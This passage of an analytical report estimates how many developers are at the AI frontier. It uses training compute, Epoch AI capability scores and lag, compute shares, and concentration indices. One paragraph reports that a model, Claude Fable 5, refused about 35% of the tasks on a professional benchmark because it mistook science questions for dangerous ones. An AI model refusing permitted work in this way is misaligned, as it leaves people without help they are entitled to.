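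Reasoning is only part of the explanation. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason in this way. V3 used about a hundredth of Grok 3's compute but scores 136.5, only about two points lower. (Epoch AI gives the same score for V3 and its March 2025 update, so the original may have been somewhat weaker.) GPT-4.5, another very large model without reasoning, was less than a point ahead of V3. DeepSeek seems to have got far more out of each FLOP in pre-training as well, perhaps through better data or a more efficient design. Some of the gap in compute could also be error in the estimate for Grok 3, though the number of chips makes a figure ten times lower hard to believe.

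These totals leave out the research before the final run, which at OpenAI costs far more than the run itself. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. It expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than the roughly $500 million xAI spent training Grok 4. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run took less.

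Synthetic data makes the total even harder to define. If a developer uses a large model to write the training text for a small one, the small model benefits from the compute that went into the large one. Epoch AI leaves open whether the small model's total should include that compute.

### Developers it misses and developers it wrongly includes

The clearest omissions from the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP list are DeepSeek and Moonshot, a Chinese start-up. In Epoch AI's table, neither has a model estimated above 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than half the threshold. But Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 144.6, both well above Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 and within three points of Grok 4.

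Other Chinese developers make the list through models that are older or less efficient than others they have released. Z.ai qualifies through two GLM-4 models, while its newer GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 fall short at about 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Alibaba qualifies through Qwen3-Max, but the July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B-A22B scores the same with about a third of the compute.

Inflection and Aramco, both barely above the threshold, are the obvious false positives. Mistral is more debatable, since it is still an active developer but its best score in the table, 134.9, is almost ten points below DeepSeek-V3.2's. For the sufficiency claim, leaving out a strong developer is a worse mistake than including a weak one, because a government that negotiates with Inflection wastes some effort, but one that overlooks DeepSeek leaves a capable developer free to continue.

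Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would add DeepSeek and Moonshot, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because it would also add the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, which released the less capable Falcon-180B in September 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Falcon-180B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released two years later, each used 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but Falcon-180B scores 111 on the ECI and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores 145.

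## Counting developers by what their models can do

Capability scores easily separate Falcon-180B from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which no compute threshold can do. But developers rarely test their models on the same benchmarks, so a count by capability depends on how Epoch AI puts results from different benchmarks on one scale.

### Comparing models that took different tests

The ECI formula gives the score to expect from a model of known capability. Rearranged, it gives the capability that a score implies:

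$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha} \ln\left(\frac{\text{score}}{1 - \text{score}}\right)$$

Suppose one model scores 60% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, and another scores 80% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the first model's capability is 150 + 4.1 = 154.1 and the second's is 140 + 13.9 = 153.9. The two models are about equally capable, even though they have no benchmark in common. This comparison is possible only because enough other models have scores on both benchmarks to show that the first is ten points harder.

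A real model has several results, and each implies a slightly different capability, so Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together and chooses the values that best predict the whole set of scores. It requires at least four benchmark results per model, so some developers are missing or represented by old models. Microsoft's newest model with a score is Phi-4, from December 2024, although the company released MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks that a model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a person.

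Epoch AI estimates the 90% interval around each score by bootstrapping, which means it redraws the data at random 500 times, repeats the fit each time, and reports the range containing the middle 90% of the scores. The interval is wide when a model has few results or when its results conflict. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Max it runs from 140.5 to 157.8, a width equal to more than a year of progress at the frontier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch AI fixed their scores by definition.

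These intervals are often too wide to settle a ranking. On September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8), and GPT-5.5 Pro was second with 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). Their intervals overlap so much that either could be the better model. Mistral's best model scored 142.5 (139.7 to 145.3), clearly behind both.

Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data, even for models that nobody has retested. It added seven more benchmarks to the index in mid-2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, so Google ended the year with the record. In the September 2026 data, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1, GPT-5.2 scored 153.3, and GPT-5.2 Pro, which now has its own score, scored 155.1. On those figures, OpenAI ended 2025 with the record. The scores below all come from the September data and can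 differ by a point or two from those given earlier.

### Three companies have held the record

Since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have had the highest-scoring model. GPT-4 kept the record for about a year, and Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of lead since then and a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

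Companies competed less than the 17 changes suggest, because in eight of them OpenAI replaced one of its own models. By September 1, 2026, the record had passed from one company to another only nine times. OpenAI had held it for about 80% of the days since GPT-4's release, Anthropic for 16% and Google for 3%. Later that month, OpenAI took it back from Anthropic with GPT-6 Astra.

Most of the changes of leader were also within the margin of error. Only five models had intervals entirely above the score of the model they replaced: o1-mini, o1, o3, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. At the other extreme, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4, which had led for a year, by 0.3 points. xAI, a fourth company, has come close to the record without taking it. Its Grok 4 was 0.6 points behind the leader in July 2025, until GPT-5 came out four weeks later.

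The sufficiency claim depends more on how few companies have held the record than on how often the lead has changed. If a government had dealt only with the current leader, another company would often have taken the lead within weeks. Dealing with all three record holders would have covered every record for three and a half years, but it would have missed xAI when it was nearly level with the leader.

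### Turning a score gap into months

Epoch AI measures the gap between countries as the time since the leader was last level with the follower's current score, counting scores within 1 point as level. The same rule works for companies. Another method draws a straight line through the record-setting models and finds when the line reached the follower's score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), compares the follower with the nearest record-setting models above and below it to put upper and lower limits on the lag.

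Take Grok 4.6, which SpaceXAI released on August 12, 2026, and which scores 156.15:

| Method | The clock starts | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Leader last level, within 1 point | March 5, 2026 (GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.55) | 5.3 months |
| Nearest record-setting model above | February 5, 2026 (GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.22) | 6.2 months |
| Trend line | About January 11, 2026 | 7.0 months |
| Nearest record-setting model below | December 11, 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.07) | 8.0 months |

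The results differ because the frontier rises in steps. GPT-5.3 Codex is only 0.07 points above Grok 4.6, so Epoch AI's rule treats the two as equal and measures the lag from the next record, set a month later. The trend line gives a longer lag because it was above the actual record at the time. It reached 156.15 in January, when the best model still scored 155.07. Measurement error affects the lag just as much. Grok 4.6's interval runs from 154.5 to 158.3, and on the trend line the low end gives a lag of about eight and a half months and the high end about five.

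Progress in steps also explains why Epoch AI finds that open-weight models lag by only four months on average, despite the 8-point gap. When a leader releases a much better model, the gap in points widens that day, but the lag in months starts at zero and grows with time.

A trend line is less sensitive to any single release, which is why scaling01 prefers it. However, it can hide a real change of pace, and its slope depends on the start date. Epoch AI now starts its line of 14 points a year in September 2024, but an earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024.

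All these methods look backwards. If the leaders stopped today, the time gained would depend on how soon a follower could reach their current level, which has to be forecast. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 estimated by looking backwards that Moonshot was about five months behind. But scaling01 expected Moonshot to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only in late December, eight and a half months after Mythos was announced. That forecast relied on a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which Epoch AI later raised to 157.3, so the delay is probably shorter.

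### Thirteen developers by lag

The table below lists each developer's best-scoring model in Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026, and shows its lag on that date. The latest models included came out in mid-August.

| Developer | Best model | Released in 2026 | ECI (90% interval) | Months since leader was level | Months behind trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 0 | 2.3 |
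| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 0 | 3.0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 16 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13 | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2 | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | August 12 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | August 13 | 155.2 (153.5–157.2) | 6.8 | 8.5 |
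| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 6.8 | 8.5 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 16 | 152.0 (150.2–154.0) | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | July 15 | 150.2 (147.2–151.9) | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | June 1 | 147.8 (143.4–150.5) | 12.8 | 14.8 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 4 | 143.1 (141.1–144.8) | 17.1 | 18.7 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 28 | 142.5 (139.7–145.3) | 17.1 | 19.2 |

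Even Anthropic is 2.3 months behind the trend line, because the line kept rising after June while nobody beat Claude Fable 5. The number of developers within each cutoff is:

| Maximum lag | By time since leader was level | By trend line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 2 | 0 |
| 3 months | 2 | 2 |
| 6 months | 6 | 2 |
| 12 months | 10 | 9 |

The six-month count is very fragile. Moonshot, Google, Alibaba and SpaceXAI all qualify by four days, so with no new releases the count would have fallen from six to two on September 6. If DeepSeek and Meta had each scored 0.1 points higher, they would have counted as level with GPT-5.3 Codex and the count would have been eight.

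A cutoff of nine months is much safer, because either method gives eight developers. They are the five American companies with the most computing power, plus Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Counting by compute and counting by capability therefore give the same leading American developers and differ mostly on Chinese ones. The 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP list left out DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are among the eight, and included Mistral, which is more than 17 months behind.

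Google's row is probably the most out of date. Its best entry is from the smaller Flash line, and the data contain no Gemini Pro model after February. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on November 10, within about a week of new flagships from Anthropic, Alibaba and OpenAI.

### Checking against a second index

Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, publishes a rival measure called the Intelligence Index. Unlike Epoch AI, it chooses how much each benchmark counts. Its results are comparable only within one version of the index. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on version 4.1.1. Four days later, version 4.2 reduced the lead to 57 to 55, and three days after that, version 4.3 put both models at 53. Neither model had changed, but Artificial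 Analysis had dropped a science test that the best models had saturated and added tests of terminal-based software work and office automation, where Astra was stronger.

On version 4.3 alone, OpenAI and Anthropic are level at the top, which agrees with the ECI. Meta comes next among the developers TRT Haber lists, with 48 for Muse Spark 1.3, one point above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the ECI, Meta's previous model, Muse Spark 1.2, was about 6 points below Sol. Muse Spark 1.3 may be much better than 1.2, or the Intelligence Index may give more weight than the ECI to what Meta's models do well. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash scores 42.

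The lag also depends heavily on the choice of index. For Kimi K3, scaling01 calculated a lag of about one and a half months on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index and more than five months on the ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index at the time, so scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness, not general capability. That seems a fair reason to prefer the ECI for counting frontier developers, although an index built around agents may better measure some of the capabilities people worry about.

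Google reached the top of the Intelligence Index with Gemini 4 Carbon, and by November Anthropic had overtaken it with Claude Fable 5.2, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google was in the second group on the ECI in September, so a developer that appears to be six months behind can be competing for the lead two or three months later.

### Where benchmark scores can mislead

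Once a model gets nearly everything right, further improvement barely changes its score. At the slope Epoch AI gives for ARC-AGI, a model 15 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty should score about 96%, and one 20 points above it should score 98.5%. Those five points represent more than four months of progress but add less than 3 percentage points to the score. In the middle of the scale, the same gain would raise a score from 50% to 74%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. None of these tests can show how far ahead the best model is, so other models may look closer to it than they are until harder tests are available.

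Training towards the test has a similar effect. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make their lag look too short. It runs its own evaluations partly because developers can choose to publish only their best results. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks, but 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested cybersecurity or biology. Epoch AI's early results on FrontierMath placed Kimi K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Artificial Analysis has raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45% so that developers have less to train on.

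Safeguards can lower a model's scores. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional assignments, because it mistook science questions for dangerous ones, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over those tasks. Such a combined score may understate what the stronger model can do, and an organization that can remove the safeguards would have access to its full ability.

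A single score also averages over fields with different leaders. In September, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* put Astra ahead by 12 percentage points on scientific work in a terminal and Fable ahead by 8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. In November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in office automation and Claude Fable 5.2 first in software engineering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims the highest score on scientific terminal work for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the danger comes from one skill, the company that most needs correcting may not be the one with the highest overall score.

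Models that developers keep internal are the hardest to account for. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Epoch AI has no score for the model, but scaling01 estimates 161, with an interval of 158 to 166. The best public model in late February scored 156.2, and no public model reached 161 until GPT-5.5 Pro in late April. If the February version was as good as the one Anthropic later announced, which scaling01 considers uncertain, Anthropic was about two months ahead of the best public models. Counting Mythos from February would add nine days to the measured lags of Moonshot, Google, Alibaba and SpaceXAI, reducing the number of developers within six months of the leader from six to two.

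## Measuring the largest developers' share of compute

Five of the eight developers within nine months of the lead are the American companies with the most computing power. Their share of the world's AI compute depends first on whether one counts the chips they own or the chips they use.

### Compute owned and compute used

Developers rank very differently by the compute they own than by the compute available to them. Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, and Meta owned about 2.3 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none. Yet Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably had slightly more compute available to it than Google DeepMind, and that Anthropic had more than Meta's lab.

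Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) covers which companies own the world's AI chips, while its *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers how much compute each developer has available for research, training and serving customers.

A developer's share of compute can depend on whether data centers are counted by owner or by user. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, a data center near Memphis with about 280,000 H100e, and its own lab, SpaceXAI, used all of it until May 2026. Anthropic then agreed to rent the whole site and part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. This doesn't change a count by owner, but a count by user moves Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic. The site equals almost a quarter of all the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

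Epoch AI counts compute as "used" if it is available to a developer, and does not estimate how often rented chips sit idle. It excludes compute that a parent company rents to others, so a Google chip that Anthropic rents counts only as Anthropic's.

Compute use is a better measure of frontier development than compute ownership, because a developer can train only on the chips it has access to. Ownership matters more for determining who could cut off a developer's access to compute, and it is more concentrated than use. Five hyperscalers hold around 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

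### How Epoch AI estimates what each developer uses

Epoch AI builds a Monte Carlo model for each developer. For every uncertain input, such as the power a data center draws, the researchers choose a range of plausible values and decide how likely each one is. A computer then picks a value for each input at random, calculates the developer's compute, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result.

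These are the results for December 2025:

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | What its power figure covers, and how new its chips are |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | The lab's share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Its power capacity, which a competitor estimated |
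| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | The lab's share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | How much of Colossus 2 was running |

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI allows for rounding and for a 10% chance that the figure includes cooling and other overheads, which would leave less power for the computers. It then assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling about half a quarter to two quarters earlier, to allow time for installation. A longer delay would mean that OpenAI had fewer of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and therefore less compute, because Blackwells do considerably more computing per watt than the older Hopper chips. A second model, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025, gives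 a similar result, with a median of 1.64 million.

For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is hardly a neutral judge of a competitor, so Epoch AI uses a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. At the median values, the calculation is:

$$1{,}377\ \text{MW} \times 865\ \text{H100e per MW} \approx 1.19\ \text{million H100e}$$

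Anthropic's cloud spending suggests a much lower figure. It reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, and 42% of OpenAI's compute would be about 730,000 H100e, below the bottom of the interval. But two Amazon campuses alone probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and it also rented large numbers of Nvidia and Google chips. Its spending may have been low because much of the capacity arrived late in the year, or because Amazon's and Google's chips are cheaper than Nvidia's. The estimate of more than a million H100e therefore seems sounder than the one based on spending.

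The median estimate of Google DeepMind's compute, worked out earlier, is 46% of Google's 3.4 million working H100e. Epoch AI gets the 3.4 million by estimating that 69% of the 4.98 million H100e Google owned were running. The 46% is less well supported. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that consists mostly of shared AI research and development. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, and Google's compute costs less because it designs many of its own chips and pays no cloud company a profit. That suggests DeepMind had a lot of compute. But Google also needs AI chips for advertising, translation, maps and self-driving cars, and nobody outside the company knows how many.

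About 1.72 million of Meta's 2.31 million H100e were running. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's lab used 52% of those, or 892,000, and adds about 91,000 that Meta may have rented from cloud companies. The rest of Meta's chips mostly run recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Epoch AI calls its estimate of the split "vibe-sy". The evidence includes offhand podcast remarks by industry analysts, who thought recommender systems used 50–60% of Meta's chips.

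SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX, now a listed company, has disclosed how many chips it has. The two Colossus sites had about 554,000 H100e in operation, and smaller sites and cloud rentals added roughly 61,000, for a total of about 615,000. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000 and allows for a one-in-three chance that another part of Colossus 2 was already running. The difference is about a tenth of a percent of world compute.

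The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most compute. Epoch AI is far more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money.

### Their share of the world total

The five medians add up to 6.13 million H100e. The share of the world total depends on which chips one includes in that total:

| World total (H100e) | Chips included | Share of the five |
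|---|---|---|
| 20 million | All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 31% |
| 16 million | Chips sold at least one quarter earlier | 38% |
| 12 million | Chips sold at least two quarters earlier | 51% |

The 20 million comes from Epoch AI's data on chip sales, which draws on earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. But a chip maker can record a sale months before anyone uses the chip. The buyer may be a company that assembles servers, which then have to be shipped to a data center and installed. The cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025 that installation took it about three months, and later that year it cut this to weeks. Epoch AI therefore uses a delay of one quarter as its reference case and two quarters as its slow case.

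The 38% figure is the fairest of the three. The estimates for the five developers cover only working chips, so comparing them with all chips sold makes their share look too small. The 51% figure makes it look too large, because if installation took two quarters everywhere, Google and Meta would also have had fewer working chips than the medians assume. With the low end of Epoch AI's range for the share of chips in operation (55% at Google and 62% at Meta), the five developers' total falls to about 5.6 million H100e, or 47% of 12 million.

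Adding medians gives only an approximate total. For example, the two parts of Meta's estimate have medians of 892,000 and 91,000, which add up to 983,000, but the median for the whole is 996,000. Several of the distributions have a long upper tail, meaning the true figure could be much further above the median than below it. The median of a sum then tends to be slightly higher than the sum of the medians.

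The total is also less uncertain than the individual intervals suggest. The five lower ends add up to 4.3 million and the five upper ends to 8.8 million, but the total would be that low or that high only if Epoch AI were wrong in the same direction about all five companies. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a 90% interval of 5.2 to 7.5 million, or 33% to 47% of the 16 million. Several of the models share assumptions about installation delays and the efficiency of Nvidia's chips, so the errors are probably not fully independent and the true interval is somewhat wider.

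In May 2026, before building its detailed models, Epoch AI concluded that the five developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. It put OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at 20–30%, and the labs at Google and Meta at about 15%. The September medians fit these estimates well. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together come to 22% if the total is 16 million, or 30% if it is 12 million, and the Google and Meta labs come to 16% of 16 million.

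Two omissions could make the estimated share too low. The OpenAI estimate probably leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, though adding even Epoch AI's high estimate of these would raise the share by less than three percentage points. Epoch AI also knows little about the labs inside Microsoft and Amazon, and its estimates cover no Chinese developer. One of these might have more compute than SpaceXAI, and the true top five would then have a larger share than the five in the table.

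Counting parent companies instead of labs changes the share much more. Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation and Meta about 1.8 million, including what it rented. Substituting these figures for their labs' brings the five companies' total to up to 8.8 million, or 55% of the 16 million, though this double-counts whatever Anthropic rents from Google. Google has promised some of the additional compute to cloud customers, but the parents could move the rest to their labs.

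The denominator changes as Epoch AI corrects its data. According to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100e, or 5% of the ownership total, in April because it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from a catch-all category. A month earlier, it had cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Corrections of this size change the five developers' share by only one or two percentage points, much less than the choice of installation delay does.

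Measuring compute in H100e can also distort comparisons between developers, because running AI agents depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips can exchange data, as well as on peak speed. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Developers with the newest chips may therefore have a larger share of the world's capacity to run agents than of its H100e.

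Nobody has a full breakdown of the other 60% or so. Epoch AI's list of likely users includes less prominent developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and groups working on recommender systems, image and video generation, robotics and biology. Most of this work is unrelated to frontier development, but much of it runs on the same kinds of chips. The 9.9 million H100e outside the five labs could support more than 300 simultaneous training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, at about 29,000 H100s each. These chips are already in use, have many different owners and are often not in clusters large enough for such a run, but a shortage of chips alone would not stop a sixth developer from training a model of that size.

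### From shares to an index

Economists have two standard ways to reduce a list of shares to one number. The first, the concentration ratio, is the combined share of the largest *k* firms. With 16 million H100e as the total, OpenAI alone had 11%, the top two had 21%, the top three had 28% and all five had 38%. The ratio is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how evenly those firms divide their share or how much any firm outside the group has.

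The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) uses every firm's share. One squares each percentage share and adds up the results:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2 + \dots$$

The HHI is 100<sup>2</sup>, or 10,000, when one firm has everything, and 10 × 10<sup>2</sup>, or 1,000, when ten firms have equal shares. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number, which is how many equal-sized firms would produce the same HHI.

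For the compute of the five developers, the result depends on whether one treats them as the whole market or as part of the world total:

| Developer | Share of the five | Squared | Share of 16 million | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 809 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 668 | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 377 | 7.4% | 55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 16.3% | 264 | 6.2% | 39 |
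| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 101 | 3.8% | 15 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **about 2,220** | **38%** | **about 325** |

(The squares come from unrounded shares.) Among themselves, the five are about as concentrated as 4.5 equal firms. This result is fairly robust to the uncertainty in DeepMind's figure. The HHI would rise to about 2,450, or 4.1 equal firms, if the true figure were at the top of its interval, and would barely change if it were at the bottom.

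The five developers contribute 325 points to the HHI for the world's compute. The full HHI would be that low only if countless tiny users divided the remaining 62%. The other users are certainly larger than that, but as long as none of them has more compute than OpenAI, the world HHI cannot exceed about 970, slightly below the 1,000 that ten equal users would produce.

The first figure describes how evenly matched the leaders are, and the second describes how much of all AI computing they account for. Neither is the HHI of frontier development, which would require each developer's share of research and training compute, excluding chips that serve customers. OpenAI devoted roughly 900,000 H100e to research and development at the end of 2025. Epoch AI finds weak evidence that DeepMind devoted about a million, and reports that Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training.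 On this measure, DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI, and Anthropic may have been closer to both than its total compute suggests. There are no comparable figures for Meta or SpaceXAI, so the index cannot yet include them.

### Why published indices disagree

Other researchers have published concentration indices for AI models that range from a few hundred to more than 5,000. The indices differ mostly because they measure shares of different things.

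Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the HHI at each stage of the AI supply chain and argues that AI models are among the least concentrated stages, partly on the basis of an HHI of about 490 for 2025, equivalent to about 20 equal-sized developers. A developer's share is its share of model releases in Epoch AI's data, so a company that releases ten modest models has ten times the share of one that releases a single, far better model. Akimitsu calls all the models in the sample frontier models, but there were 164 of them in 2025, far too many for all to have been near the top. The figure shows that many organizations can build and release a substantial model, but it is a poor guide to how many can build the best one.

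Akimitsu's second figure is 1,149, equivalent to about nine equal-sized firms. It is based on shares of activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies. On July 20, 2026, the largest provider had 19% of that activity and no other had as much as 16%. These shares measure use, so popular models count for more, but they cover only one day on one platform. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity there, and customers who go directly to ChatGPT or Claude are not counted. OpenAI serves around a billion people, so its share on OpenRouter is a poor guide to its share of the whole market. People who want to switch between models also have more reason to use a service like OpenRouter, which probably makes the market look more fragmented than it is.

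*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of the prices that companies charge for running language models, gives a much higher figure. It estimates that the HHI of the market for running these models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%. The four largest firms' combined share fell from about 95% to 81%. These HHI values are equivalent to a market of 2.2 equal-sized firms in 2023 and 4.8 in 2026.

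It is plausible that OpenAI's early dominance faded, but the exact figures are uncertain. Du's main data sets cover prices, model releases and training costs, but not how much each company sold, so Du acknowledges that the market shares are proxies. The study is also about selling access to finished models, and a company can sell a lot of cheap access without being near the frontier.

Akimitsu obtains the highest HHI by grouping developers by country, at 5,539 for 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023. Part of the recent rise may be due to the small sample, because the 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an HHI of about 4,040 from those two countries alone. Grouping firms by country can only raise the index, since it treats all American developers, for example, as one participant.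 The result doesn't help much in counting developers, but it is relevant to who could correct them. An HHI of 4,040 corresponds to about 2.5 equal-sized countries, so a correction that governments impose might need far fewer parties than one that companies agree among themselves.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure of concentration, each organization's share of the supply, investment and working relationships between organizations. The researchers used a language model to extract these relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, such as news articles and press releases. For relationships that involve AI models, the HHI is 0.036 on a scale where a monopoly scores 1. This equals 360 on the usual scale and is equivalent to about 28 equal-sized organizations.

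Cen and colleagues' extraction seems reliable. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were fully correct, four had sources they could no longer check, and one had the wrong status. But counting relationships doesn't account for their size, so a contract for an entire data center can count the same as a small company adding a chatbot to its website. They say that shares of revenue would probably show higher concentration. They also started their search from 36 model providers and used mainly English-language sources, so the result partly depends on where they looked.

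| What the shares measure | HHI | Effective number | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, among the five developers only | 2,220 | 4.5 | December 2025 | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| World compute in operation | 325 to 970 | 10 to 31 | December 2025 | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| Model releases, by developer | 490 | 20 | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Activity on OpenRouter, by provider | 1,149 | 8.7 | July 20, 2026 | Akimitsu |
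| Sales of access to models (proxies) | 2,086 | 4.8 | Early 2026 | Du |
| Model releases, by country | 5,539 | 1.8 | January–July 2026 | Akimitsu |
| Documented relationships involving models | 360 | 28 | November 2022 to October 2026 | Cen and colleagues |

Of these measures, the five developers' share of compute most closely reflects frontier development, because it measures the main physical input and covers companies near the top. Its weakness is that the five were chosen in advance. Du's figure is almost the same only by coincidence, since it describes a different set of companies selling something different.

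### The 1,800 mark

American antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800, which corresponds to fewer than 5.6 equally sized firms. Their 2023 merger guidelines lowered this threshold from the 2,500 set in 2010. Du uses the old threshold and calls the market for model access "moderately concentrated" at 2,086, but it is highly concentrated under the current guidelines.

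It would be a mistake to apply the "highly concentrated" mark to the five developers' score of 2,220, because any five firms would pass it if all others were ignored. Five equal firms score 2,000, the lowest score possible for a group of five. Measured against the world's compute, the same five companies with the same chips score far below the mark.

Antitrust agencies avoid this problem by first defining the market, meaning the set of products that customers could reasonably switch between. They then use the HHI as a starting point for deciding which mergers deserve a closer look. Akimitsu cites economists who warn that a high HHI does not prove a lack of competition, because efficient firms can win a large share by being better. Nobody has settled what the market is for frontier AI. It could be training compute, the sale of access to models, or the ability to build a model with a particular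 dangerous skill.

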